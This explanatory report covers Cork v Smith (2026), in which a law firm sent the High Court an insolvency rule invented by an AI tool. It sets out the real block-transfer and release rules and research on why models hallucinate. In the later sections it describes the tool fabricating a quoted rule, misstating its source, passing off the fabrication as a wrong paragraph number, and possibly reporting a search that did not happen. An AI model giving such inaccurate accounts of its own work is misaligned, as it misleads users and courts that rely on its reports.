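# The invented insolvency rule that Pinsent Masons cited to the High Court (Cork v Smith, 2026)

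## The case in outline and the terms it uses

*Cork v Smith* is a 2026 case in the High Court of England and Wales in which a law firm, Pinsent Masons, quoted to the judge a rule of insolvency law that does not exist. The judge had asked the firm what power he had to grant one part of an order it wanted for its clients. A recently qualified solicitor at the firm put the question to an AI tool, which produced the wording of a rule that settled the point in the clients' favour. Nobody at the firm seems to have looked up the real rule before it sent that wording to the court in a letter, presenting it as law. The judge could not find the wording anywhere and asked where it came from. The firm replied in a second letter that it had been a summary of other provisions, which was untrue on the evidence the judge later saw. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, concluded on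 22 May that both letters had misled the court, and he criticised the firm and two of its more senior lawyers by name. By then the firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales.

### The clients and their application

The applicants, Anthony Cork and Stephen Cork, asked the court to transfer a set of insolvency cases from the respondent, Mark Smith, who was changing firms. Smith did not oppose the application, attend the hearing or send a lawyer.

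All three men work in insolvency, where licensed practitioners take charge when a company or a person cannot pay their debts. The judge did not name their firm, but it was very probably Cork Gully, in London. Cork Gully (2025) announced the sale of the key assets of Destiny Pharma, a biotechnology company in liquidation, and named Smith and Stephen Cork as the two practitioners in charge. The Insolvency Service's *Insolvency practitioner details*, an entry in the official register, also lists Stephen Cork at that firm. So the case looks like routine administration after a colleague left.

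Destiny Pharma illustrates what insolvency practitioners do, though it may or may not have been among the cases that were transferred. Smith and Stephen Cork became its joint administrators in August 2024 and its joint liquidators a year later. An administrator runs an insolvent company to try to rescue it or, failing that, to get more for its creditors than immediate closure would. A liquidator sells the company's remaining assets, pays creditors from the money available and brings the company to an end. A practitioner in charge of a case, in either of these posts or in several others, is called an office-holder.

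A practitioner may be office-holder in many cases at once, and leaving them would normally require a separate procedure for each. The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016, the procedural code for this area of law, therefore let the court transfer many cases together from one practitioner to another by a block transfer order. The court can do this when an office-holder dies, retires, or is otherwise unable or unwilling to continue. Smith's list contained a small number of administrations and voluntary liquidations.

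In the draft order, Pinsent Masons also asked the court to give Smith his release. A release frees a departing office-holder from liability for how they ran a case; the statutory term for administrators is "discharge". The request prompted the judge's question, because the court can clearly release an administrator but perhaps not a liquidator.

### The judge

Insolvency and Companies Court judges are specialists who sit in the High Court, mostly in London. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists their field as personal and corporate insolvency and company law in *High Court Masters, Costs Judges and Insolvency and Companies Court Judges*. Until 2018 their title was Registrar in Bankruptcy, and the insolvency rules still use the term "the registrar". The Ministry of Justice explained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Alteration of Judicial Titles* (2018) that the new title would make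 it clear to court users that a judge was hearing their case. Appeals from these judges' decisions go to a single judge of the Chancery Division, the part of the High Court that includes the insolvency courts.

Judge Mullen's background probably made him more likely than most readers to notice an invented insolvency rule. He has been an Insolvency and Companies Court judge since 2018 and was previously a barrister whose practice included insolvency and company law. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Insolvency and Companies Court Judge Mullen*, he is also the general editor of *Tolley's Insolvency Law*, a reference work for practitioners.

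He could also easily have missed it. Judges handle block transfer applications as "boxwork", electronic paperwork that they fit around their other work, with no set time and almost never a hearing. The applicant's solicitors file no written argument, and if the papers seem correct, the judge makes the order. Nobody opposes the application, so there is no opposing lawyer to check what the applicant's solicitors tell the court. Mullen regarded that as a particular vulnerability of this kind of case.

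### The lawyers

Three solicitors of different seniority at Pinsent Masons worked on the application. As is usual in a large firm, associates are qualified solicitors employed by the firm, senior associates have more experience, and a partner ranks above both and is responsible for their work.

The junior solicitor, called "Lawyer A" or "LA" in the judgment, was an associate who had fairly recently joined the Roll, the official list of people qualified to practise as solicitors. The senior associate, who qualified in 2018, worked in the firm's restructuring department and shared the day-to-day running of the matter with the junior solicitor. The partner had more than 25 years' experience as a solicitor and had been a partner since 2012. He supervised the other two but had little to do with this application. He approved the first of the two letters to the court but, it seems, did not see the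 second before it was sent.

Only the junior solicitor used the AI tool. The senior associate knew that the junior solicitor sometimes used AI, but she and the partner both told the court that they had not known of its use in this case. Under the SRA's code of conduct, solicitors are still accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

After Pinsent Masons cited the invented rule, the applicants replaced the firm with Irwin Mitchell. Pinsent Masons instructed Clyde & Co to represent it and sent a senior barrister to the hearing.

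### Language models and hallucinations

A language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, from which it learns which words, or pieces of words, tend to follow which. It answers questions and drafts letters by the same process of prediction. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary told judges that a public chatbot gives them the most likely combination of words, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

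When a language model's likely words are false but presented as fact, the result is usually called a hallucination. The term is a little misleading because it suggests a malfunction, when the model can produce true and false sentences by the same process, and the false ones may read just as well. The judges' guidance of October 2025 counts both made-up cases and references to non-existent legislation as hallucinations. The text at the centre of *Cork v Smith* is invented legislation.

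Very little is public about the AI tool. Pinsent Masons was piloting it internally, and the judge named neither the tool nor any model behind it, though the chats he quoted read like the output of a language model. Global Legal Post, in *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer*, described it as a project that the firm was developing, but according to the judgment the firm was only trying out a program. It is unclear whether the firm built, bought or adapted the program.

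### The sequence of events

The whole affair took a little over two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Date of the application for a block transfer order, which Pinsent Masons prepared for the applicants. |
| 20 March | The court office emails the judge's query: what power is there to order release? The junior solicitor begins asking the AI tool about it the same day. |
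| 30 March | The firm sends the first letter, which quotes the invented rule as Rule 12.37(5) of the 2016 Rules. |
| 14 April | The judge, back from the Easter vacation, has looked for the rule and not found it. The court office emails the firm to ask where the words come from. |
| 15 April | The firm sends the second letter, dated the day before, which calls the invented rule a summary. |
| 16 April | The judge orders witness statements by 30 April and lists a hearing. |
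| 8 May | The judge makes the block transfer order by consent. The applicants have changed solicitors by now. |
| 18 May | The hearing takes place. |
| 22 May | The judge publishes his judgment. |

The firm sent its first letter ten days after the court's query, and the junior solicitor took a holiday during that time. The second letter took one day. In it, the firm had to account for a quotation that the judge had just said was false.

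The order of 8 May gave the applicants the substance of what they had asked for, on slightly different terms from the original draft. That concluded the insolvency part of the case, but the judge kept the hearing in the diary to decide whether to take further action over the lawyers' conduct.

### Two mistakes in the press coverage

The false authority in the case was a single passage of text attributed to a real rule, Rule 12.37(5), which deals with something else. The judge did not accuse Pinsent Masons of inventing any cases. The legal press covered the case widely and, for the most part, accurately, but *BigLaw AI Blunder* (LawFuel, 2026) reported that the firm had given the court "entirely fictitious case citations", meaning references to earlier court decisions that do not exist. The mistake may have arisen because such citations are the best-known way for lawyers to get into trouble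 with AI. The Law Gazette's looser phrase, "references which featured AI hallucinations", could be misread in the same way.

The other error is about where the AI-generated material appeared. Canadian Lawyer, in *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*, placed the hallucinated references in "the firm's submissions", which readers could easily take to mean the application itself. The firm's witnesses said the junior solicitor used the AI tool for the two letters to the court, not for the documents supporting the application.

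The difference mattered to the applicants. After reading the two letters, the judge began to doubt whether he could rely on anything the firm had filed, including Anthony Cork's witness statement. He at first directed Cork to come to court and confirm the statement in person, but later released him from that duty and called him blameless.

### What the judgment rests on

Almost everything known about what happened inside Pinsent Masons comes from material the firm itself handed over. Three people made witness statements: the senior associate, the partner, and the firm's compliance officer, who had played no part in the application. The senior associate attached her emails and Teams messages with the junior solicitor. The compliance officer produced the firm's AI policy and, most usefully, some 59 pages of transcripts of the junior solicitor's chats with the AI tool. Another partner, who chairs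 the firm's innovation board, wrote to the court about the pilot and the safeguards the firm was adding.

The chats and messages are the best of this evidence. The participants wrote them at the time, before anyone had reason to expect that a judge would read them, and some carry a time to the minute. Mullen thought that in large measure they "speak for themselves". They are a good record of what the junior solicitor typed and what came back. They are a much poorer guide to anything that happened away from the screen, or to what the junior solicitor believed. (The judgment also reproduces only extracts, so outside readers depend on the judge's selection.)

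The witness statements need more caution. The senior associate and the partner confirmed theirs under oath, and the judge found both witnesses frank. But there was no cross-examination, the questioning by an opposing lawyer to test a witness's account, and nobody challenged them when they said they had not known about the AI. The judge accepted for the purposes of the hearing that neither had meant to mislead him.

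The judge said explicitly that he was making no final findings of fact about any of the three lawyers. He had to decide whether their conduct called for further action, and of what kind, and for that he needed only the facts as they appeared from the papers. He left the SRA to investigate what had happened and decide whether anyone had broken its rules.

The largest gap is the junior solicitor's own account, because the firm submitted no statement from them. It cited their junior status, its duties to them as an employee and the two senior lawyers' part in the letters. It offered to arrange evidence from them if the court wanted it, but the judge decided against spending more court time on the matter. It is therefore uncertain whether the junior solicitor ever opened the real rule. The judge assumed that they had not, which he called the interpretation most favourable to them. He wrote that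 if they had read the rule and sent the first letter anyway, he would struggle to see how they could honestly have believed what they were putting before the court.

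## The insolvency question the judge asked, and what the real rule says

On 20 March 2026 the judge queried one clause of the draft order. In it, Pinsent Masons had asked the court to release Mark Smith in every case on his list, 28 days after a notice of the transfer appeared in the Gazette, the official journal of public notices. Smith would not have to apply to the Secretary of State, the government minister whose department oversees insolvency. Mullen could see a power to do this for administrations, but he could find "no express power" for liquidations. This was a real gap in the law, and the invented rule fitted it closely.

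### Rules 12.36 to 12.38

Three provisions of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* govern block transfers. Rule 12.36 gives the court its power, which applies when an office-holder is leaving and it is "expedient" to move some or all of their cases in a single transaction. Lexis+'s *Block transfer orders for insolvency office-holders*, a checklist for lawyers, gives a change of firm as an example of being "unable or unwilling" to continue, though the rule's wording doesn't obviously cover it. The court can appoint a qualified replacement as liquidator, administrator or trustee in bankruptcy, or to a few other posts. The rule does not deal with the release of the person leaving.

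The procedure works best when everyone agrees. Mills & Reeve's *Hostile block transfer application dismissed* (2020) describes an attempt to use it against unwilling practitioners. A company had transferred its business, including work in progress on insolvency appointments, to a new company for no payment. The old company's liquidators sued over the transfer and also applied to take over the appointments. The law firm's headline called the second application "too much, too soon", and the court dismissed it.

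Rule 12.37 deals with the application. Under paragraph (1), an applicant may ask the court to:

- bring cases from other courts into the High Court, and send them back afterwards;
- remove the outgoing office-holder and appoint a replacement, using powers that paragraphs (2) and (3) list;
- make, under sub-paragraph (e), any other order that is "necessary or expedient in connection with" those steps.

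A wide range of people can apply under paragraph (4), including the outgoing office-holder, the proposed replacement, any creditor in one of the cases and the Secretary of State. The applicant must attach a schedule of the cases, evidence of why the transfer is expedient and the replacement's written consent. An outgoing office-holder who isn't an applicant must be a respondent, which is why Smith was one.

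Rule 12.38 is the legal basis for handling these cases as boxwork. A judge who is not ready to make the order on the papers can ask for more evidence, add respondents or postpone the application for further consideration. There is no standard form of order, and Mullen remarked that some drafts seem to ask for things the court cannot grant. A judge who doubts a clause can have the court office ask the applicant's solicitors to justify or change it. Pinsent Masons received an ordinary query of this kind.

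### Who decides when an office-holder is released

Ministers made the Rules under powers in the *Insolvency Act 1986*, the main insolvency statute, and the Act itself deals with release. Administrators and voluntary liquidators are both released at some point after they leave office, but they differ in who fixes the date.

Paragraph 98 of Schedule B1 to the *Insolvency Act 1986* governs the discharge date for administrators. In some cases the creditors or their committee can choose the date, but the paragraph also allows discharge "in any case, at a time specified by the court". Courts use this power routinely. In *Mable Commercial Funding Ltd (In Administration), Re*, a 2025 judgment on the National Archives site, the judge said it had become usual to set the discharge date 28 days after the registration of a closing notice, with an exception for claims that the administrators already knew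 about.

For voluntary liquidators, section 173 has different answers for different kinds of departure. If the creditors remove a liquidator and don't vote against release, it takes effect when the registrar of companies has notice of the departure. If the liquidator resigns, the Rules prescribe the time. But the Secretary of State decides, on the liquidator's application, in four situations:

- the creditors removed the liquidator and voted against release;
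- the liquidator had to leave under section 171(4), which applies to someone who is no longer qualified to act;
- the liquidator left under section 171(7), at the end of a creditors' voluntary liquidation, and a creditor objected to the release in time;
- the court removed the liquidator, which is section 173(2)(b)(ii).

Loss of qualification and objections from creditors both suggest that something has gone wrong. Parliament may have assumed the same about removal by the court, since a court that removes a liquidator is often acting on a complaint. But a block transfer order is also a removal by the court, so a liquidator who has merely changed jobs falls into the same group as one whom the creditors distrust. Companies House's *Notice of release of former liquidator by Secretary of State* (2017) is the form for release by the Secretary of State, with boxes for the date of the release and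 the reason for it.

Even after a liquidator's release, the court can use section 212 of the Act, a quick procedure against delinquent directors and liquidators. Paragraph 75 of Schedule B1 preserves a similar power over administrators after their discharge.

### A worked example

Suppose a practitioner is the administrator of a bakery and the liquidator of a garage in voluntary liquidation. She takes a job at another firm, and a colleague at the old firm agrees to take over both cases. One block transfer order can replace her with the colleague in both posts.

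For the bakery, the judge can set the date of her discharge in the same order, perhaps 28 days after the Gazette notice. For the garage, she must apply separately to the Secretary of State under section 173, because the court removed her. Until the minister fixes a date, she has no release for her work on that liquidation. If the garage's creditors had removed her without voting against her release, she would not have needed to apply.

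This is a minor nuisance with two companies, but for a practitioner with dozens of liquidations it undoes much of the convenience of a block transfer. It is understandable, then, that solicitors ask the court to deal with release as well. In both its letters, Pinsent Masons offered as a fallback an order giving discharge for the administrations alone, which would have followed the Act.

### The invented rule beside the real one

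The first letter cited Rule 12.37(5) as the "express power" to order release. The real Rule 12.37(5) restricts who may apply. If any of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator, the applicant must be someone whom the Act allows to apply for that administrator's replacement, or must apply jointly with such a person. A professional body, for example, appears in the general list in paragraph (4), but it must also satisfy paragraph (5) if the schedule includes an administration.

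| | The invented rule | The real Rule 12.37(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the court may put in its order | Who may make the application |
| Cases it covers | Any replacement of an office-holder | Only transfers that include an administrator |
| Characteristic wording | "such provision as it thinks fit" | "an application may not be made unless" |
| Effect | Gives the court a wide discretion | Narrows the choice of applicants |
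| Release | The first item in a lettered list | No mention |

The AI tool generated the left-hand version when the junior solicitor asked it for the exact wording, and it was a good imitation. It cited a real provision, since the application was made under Rule 12.37 and that rule does have a paragraph (5). It also matched the style of the real rules, opening with "The court may", referring to "this rule" and ending with two lettered items. Even the breadth of the power would have seemed familiar to a lawyer who half-remembered these rules, because the real sub-paragraph (1)(e) also has an open-ended phrase about orders "in connection with" the transfer.

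Most importantly, the invented rule supplied the power to order release that the judge had asked for. The first item on its list was "the release of the outgoing officeholder". The senior associate had also been puzzled by an earlier matter in which a court refused to release liquidators. She had looked in the Act for an express power and found none, yet she had seen courts grant release on other occasions. A specific rule that she had overlooked would have explained both.

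There were small signs that the text was false. The Rules hyphenate "office-holder" throughout these provisions, and the invented text does not. The invented text also refers to an order "made under this rule", but Rule 12.37 is about applications, and the power to make a block transfer order is in Rule 12.36. Few busy readers would notice either mistake. More seriously, the invented rule would have let the court do what the Act leaves to the Secretary of State, and rules made under an Act don't normally override it. That conflict was a reason to look the provision up, but it didn't prove that the text was false.

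### The judge's provisional view

Without the invented rule, the court might still have the power under two real provisions. Mullen considered both and doubted that either was enough.

The more promising is Rule 12.37(1)(e), which refers to "necessary or expedient" orders, and the firm fell back on it in the second letter. An advocate could argue that release goes naturally with removal, and that a procedure designed to save separate applications should not require the outgoing liquidator to make them. The judge answered that paragraph (1) only lists what an application may ask for. On his reading, sub-paragraph (e) covers extra orders that the court already has power to make from some other source. It does not confer "a blanket jurisdiction", which would contradict section 173.

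He took a similar view of Rule 12.38(1), which allows the judge to make "such order" as the judge "thinks just". He thought the rule let the judge choose the appropriate order when dealing with an application without a hearing, but created no new powers. More generally, he saw this part of the Rules as an administrative mechanism for asking the court to use powers it has elsewhere in the Act or the Rules.

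The wording of Rule 12.37 gives the judge some support he did not mention. In its list of removal powers, the entries for administration, compulsory winding up and bankruptcy each cite Rule 12.36(2) alongside the Act, but the entry for voluntary winding up cites only section 108 of the Act. So for the only kind of liquidation on Smith's list, the Rules refer the court back to the Act even for the power to remove. Rule 12.36(2) is slightly at odds with the judge's general description, because it states that the court "has the power" to make a block transfer order. But that is a power to appoint a replacement, and it offers little basis for a release.

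The judge's reading seems the better one on the text alone. He made clear that he was not deciding the point. He had heard no argument about it and set out the problem only to explain why he had sent the query.

### Courts that had granted release anyway

Mullen acknowledged that there "appear to be differing views", and notices in the Gazette support this. On 8 March 2026, twelve days before Mullen's query, District Judge Banks in Manchester removed a practitioner from more than 50 companies in a single order. According to The Gazette's *Block Transfer of Appointments Between Office Holders in Insolvency Cases*, the order released him 14 days after publication and excused him from applying to the Secretary of State under section 173(2)(b). An earlier Gazette notice with the same title records that the same judge made an almost identically worded order on 12 November 2025. In December 2024,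 the Manchester court released a different practitioner "as liquidator, administrator and trustee", according to The Gazette's *Block Transfer of Insolvency Cases*.

Other orders have followed the Act more closely. Under one in The Gazette (2025), with a notice dated 9 July, the outgoing office-holder would be released "upon application to the Secretary of State". Another notice in The Gazette gives a compromise, with release after 28 days or at whatever later time the Secretary of State might determine.

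These notices are good evidence of what courts have ordered, but they contain no reasons, so they say little about what the law is. The two most explicit orders came from one judge on applications by overlapping groups of practitioners, which suggests that solicitors were reusing a template. If nobody opposed those applications either, the judges may have approved the clause without anyone raising the question. The Manchester orders did at least let creditors apply to have the terms changed.

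### Whether anyone has settled the point since

No later judgment appears to have decided whether the court can release a voluntary liquidator in a block transfer order. The *Cork* case ended without a decision on this point. The judgment does not explain how the consent order of 8 May differed from the original draft, so it is unclear whether the court released Smith as liquidator.

Commentators have been more interested in the AI than in the insolvency question. The insolvency practitioner Elliot Green discussed the case on his firm Oliver Elliot's website, in a post last updated on 17 August 2026, but took no position on whether the power exists. Section 173 still left the matter to the Secretary of State in late August. The Gazette notice of a later block transfer order from the same London court, dated 26 June, covers the removal of an administrator and liquidator without mentioning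 release, which might hint at more cautious drafting. But the notice is only a summary, and the order itself may have dealt with release.

The question could stay open for a long time. The outgoing liquidator wants the release, the replacement usually has no reason to object, and a creditor would need a grievance worth the cost of going to court. A judge who doubts the power can ask applicants to remove the clause, and most will probably agree, since they need the transfer much more than the release.

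## How the AI tool produced a rule that does not exist

The junior solicitor put the judge's query to the AI tool on 20 March, the day the query arrived, and the tool gave false statements of law almost from the start. The invented rule appeared partway through that day's chats. Some of the same phrases had appeared in the tool's earlier answers as part of a different rule.

The transcript extracts in the judgment don't show how the tool arrived at its answers. The tool's model, standing instructions and any databases it could access are unknown, so any explanation of a particular answer is an inference from how language models generally work.

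### The first answers on 20 March

One of the first sources the tool gave for the power to order release was Rule 12.39, which it described as a rule that "expressly provides for block transfer orders" and lets the court make consequential directions "as it thinks fit". The real Rule 12.39 is about opening and inspecting the court's file on an insolvency case. The tool then built a respectable legal argument on the rule it had made up: release is an obvious consequence of a transfer, and it would be anomalous if the court could order one without the other.

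A language model on its own cannot look up the Insolvency Rules. It calculates each next word from a vast set of internal numbers set during training, and whatever it retains of the Rules is spread through those numbers. That is usually enough to reproduce the vocabulary and style of a legal argument, which appear in a vast number of documents, but it may not be enough to reproduce the contents of one procedural rule. A program that searches a database for Rule 12.39 returns the stored text or reports that there is no such entry, whereas a language model can produce a fluent description whether or not the rule exists.

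The junior solicitor then typed "what about 12.37?", the rule named on the front of the application. The reply began "You are right to raise Rule 12.37" and attributed to paragraph (5) an express power to release the outgoing office-holder. This was the first appearance of Rule 12.37(5). The tool didn't withdraw its answer about Rule 12.39, but generated a distinction in which Rule 12.37 was mainly for individual replacements, Rule 12.39 was for block transfers, and the express release power in Rule 12.37 had not carried over to Rule 12.39. Mullen could make no sense of this, since Rule 12.37 is entirely about block transfers.

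The most likely explanation is that the earlier answer was still in the conversation. A model predicts each new passage from all the text already in it, true or false. Because the conversation already contained a Rule 12.39 about block transfers, the model gave Rule 12.37 a different subject, "individual replacements".

The wording of the question probably steered the answer too. It hinted, without stating, that Rule 12.37 might be the solution, and the model was continuing text that included this hint. Developers also refine their models using people's ratings of sample answers, which can strengthen the effect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

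AI models sometimes accept a false premise in a legal question. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models with yes-or-no questions that paired a real article of a data protection law with the wrong subject. The models accepted the false pairing in 19% of 52 answers and rejected it in 64%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. One question asked how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes organisations file their assessments in a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

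Their results are mixed. On GDPR questions written by a legal expert, a system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search made at least one unsupported claim in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions and 16% of its answers to general research questions. On a separate set of 13 false-premise questions, the same system made no unsupported claims. A leading question seems to raise the risk of a false answer without making one certain, and "what about 12.37?" was less leading than any of these false-premise questions.

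Another difficulty was that the right answer to the judge may have been that no express power existed. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when none of the answers offered is correct. It used 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what an American court decided in a cited case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case and included an option to say that none was correct. Six language models still chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better.

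### From a description to a quotation

A little later the junior solicitor asked the tool for the contents of sections 173 and 174 of the Insolvency Act. The tool described section 173 as a provision on compulsory liquidation, when it covers voluntary liquidation. Worse, it said that the court decides when a liquidator removed by the court gets their release. In the real section the Secretary of State decides, which was the reason for the judge's query. The tool got other details right, such as the timing for a liquidator who dies and the exception for section 212.

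The tool also contradicted itself. Later in the chats it proposed that the firm agree with the court that sections 173 and 174 contain no express power, although its own version of section 173 contained one. The contradiction suggests that the tool was not working from the text of the Act.

Then the junior solicitor typed "tell me exactly what 12.37(5) says". The tool opened its reply with "Based on my general legal knowledge", set out the invented rule as a quotation, and added a warning that the wording might be inexact.

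Most of that quotation can be traced to the tool's earlier answers. The power to act "as it thinks fit" first appeared in the answer about Rule 12.39, where it covered "consequential directions". The next answer placed the power in Rule 12.37(5), where it covered "consequential provision" along with the release of the outgoing office-holder. The final version dropped "consequential", added a second item about ongoing proceedings and set everything out like a statutory rule. The tool seems to have turned its own earlier description into a quotation, but the judge left out parts of the chats in between, so there may have been other steps.

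Rule numbers and exact wording are particularly hard for a model to recall. Many documents discuss the release of liquidators in general terms, and a model can learn the concept from any of them, but far fewer give a rule's number and its exact wording. Alrajeh asked models which article of a law governed a given subject. They were right 94% to 100% of the time for the well-known GDPR, but for Saudi Arabia's more obscure Personal Data Protection Law they gave a wrong article in 60% to 77% of answers, whether the question was in English or Arabic. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

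In that study, 40% of the wrong citations on Saudi questions that had an answer were within three articles of the right one. Similarly, Rule 12.39 is three rules away from Rule 12.36, which actually contains the power to make a block transfer order. The models also gave 91% of their fabrications a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1, so these scores would have been little help to a user. This chapter of the procedural rules is probably obscure, although English insolvency law as a whole is not.

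*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) put 100 everyday legal problems to three leading models of late 2024, setting each problem in London, Los Angeles and Sydney. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then compared the models' summaries of the law with the provisions the models cited. For London, 55% of the answers contained an error and 37% a major one. Only 0.5% of answers across the three cities cited a law that didn't exist. In the other failures, the model named real legislation but cited a provision missing from it or misdescribed a provision. The invented rule is an error of this kind, which is harder to spot than a made-up statute because the citation looks right.

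### Why training and testing reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual ways of training and testing models push them to guess when they lack a fact, rather than reply that they don't know. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Some facts follow a pattern that the model can learn, as spelling mostly does, but birthdays don't. Nothing else about a person reveals the date, and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. The model can only know a birthday if it appeared in the training text. The number of birthdays that appear there exactly once helps estimate how many never appear, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly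 once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts right after pretraining.

They also prove a more general result, that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose a model would misjudge 10% of the statements in a test that is half true and half false. Then roughly 20% or more of what it generates will be wrong, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The factor of two is easiest to see with a model that knows nothing about a subject. It would get about half of a true-or-false test wrong by guessing, but nearly everything it wrote from scratch would be false.

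A rule number is much like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, though they did not study legislation. Nobody could work out from the idea of release whether a power to order it would be in Rule 12.37(5) or Rule 12.39. But the style of a rule does follow patterns, which would explain how the tool could get the style right and the content wrong.

The paper's proof about hallucination applies to any system fitted to the statistics of language, however it produces its sentences. Models write one word at a time, but the paper points out that people also speak that way. Next-word prediction therefore describes how the tool wrote the invented rule better than it explains why the rule was false.

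The second half of the paper's argument concerns what happens after pretraining, when developers try to improve the model and measure it on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a test of 100 questions, for example, a model might be able to answer 70 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 70 if it answered "I don't know" to the other 30, but 73 on average if it guessed. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

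They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points. On the same test, the model that guessed would gain 3 points from lucky answers and lose 243 on the other 27, finishing at minus 170, while the model that answered "I don't know" would still have 70.

The tool's behaviour fits this theory only in part. It guessed, but it also attached a warning, so its training had not removed every sign of doubt. Researchers also disagree about how far better training could go. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by other researchers that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could easily avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replying "I don't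 know". Both can be true, since such a system would be very limited, though it would have been adequate for finding the text of Rule 12.37(5).

### Repetition, a failed search and a mistaken source

On 30 March the junior solicitor, back from holiday, had the tool draft the letter to the court. At 2.27pm they asked it again for the exact contents of Rule 12.37(5), and it produced the same text as before.

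Repetition can be a sign that an AI tool's answer is right if the tool produced each answer separately. Curran and colleagues ran every question ten times and found that the more often the most common answer came up, the less likely it was to be wrong, with a correlation of about -0.9. In each run, the model had no earlier answer to copy. But by the afternoon of 30 March the invented rule was already in the conversation, in the draft letter, so repeating it required no knowledge of insolvency law.

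The tool then offered to search for the rule, and the junior solicitor accepted. The tool announced a search, then wrote, "I was not able to retrieve the precise legislative text automatically." It is unclear from the published extracts whether any search took place. A language model can search only if the program around it has a search function. The model writes a request, and the program fetches the material and adds it to the conversation. If the pilot tool had no such function, the offer and the report of failure were just more predicted text. If it had one, the search may have failed for an ordinary technical reason.

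The junior solicitor then asked where the quotation came from. The tool replied that it came from "your own message in this conversation". Mullen found this partly true, because the junior solicitor's request for a letter had referred to the supposed power. But the tool had produced the wording ten days earlier.

The judgment doesn't make clear whether the chats of 20 and 30 March were one conversation. If the second was a new conversation, the model probably had no access to the first, so the junior solicitor's message would have been the earliest place it could find the wording. The solicitor would then have given the tool's invented rule back to it as an instruction. If the chats were one conversation, the model had access to its own earlier answer and still gave the wrong origin.

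The tool had no dependable record of its sources to consult. Training changes a model's internal numbers without recording which document each phrase came from. When a user asks for a source or for reasons, the model predicts what a suitable answer would look like, and the result may be right, wrong or a mixture. Mullen thought the junior solicitor might have been trying to draw out the tool's "reasoning" in the later chats, perhaps without realising that there had been none.

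### What changed when the tool had the real rule

On 14 April, after the judge had reported that he couldn't find the words anywhere in the Rules, the tool placed the power in Rule 12.37(8) instead and attributed the problem to a wrong paragraph number. It was again relying on its general legal knowledge. The real Rule 12.37(8) requires the applicant to attach a schedule of the cases.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out legal work, distinguishes between a source that doesn't exist, a real source whose contents are described inaccurately, and a correct article cited with the wrong paragraph or item. The third is a clerical slip, which a lawyer can correct by changing a number. The tool presented the firm's error as a slip of this kind, but no paragraph anywhere contained the power.

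The junior solicitor then pasted in the whole of Rule 12.37 and told the tool to use it. The tool correctly replied that the quoted wording "does not appear anywhere in Rule 12.37" and that the rule contains no express power to order release. The only relevant change in the published extracts is that the tool now had the rule's text. It could compare the quoted wording with that text, which is much easier than recalling the rule from training.

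Researchers have found the same effect in English insolvency law. *A generative AI-based legal advice tool for small businesses in distress* (2025) describes the Insolvency Bot, a program that finds relevant legal material and adds it to the user's question before a language model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers marked the answers much as a law school would, and the bot did better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did without the extra material. Wood, in *Can AI handle legal questions yet?*, reports that newer models gain even more from it, but Wood helped to build the bot and gives no figures, so this finding needs some caution.

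The effect also appears in other legal systems. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model got 35% of its references to laws and precedents wrong without sample answers and 31% with them. Adding the text of the law to the samples lowered the error rate for every model in the study.

In the most recent test, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool for searching the legislation, and finally with the text of the sections the court had relied on. The table shows five models' scores out of ten under the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme.

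| Model | From memory | With a search tool | With the right sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| Muse Ember | 3.97 | 6.03 | 6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

Models with little knowledge of Thai law improved most when given the law, provided they could use it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the search tool but never used it, so its score fell slightly. This matters to a law firm choosing software because a product can include a search function and still answer without using it.

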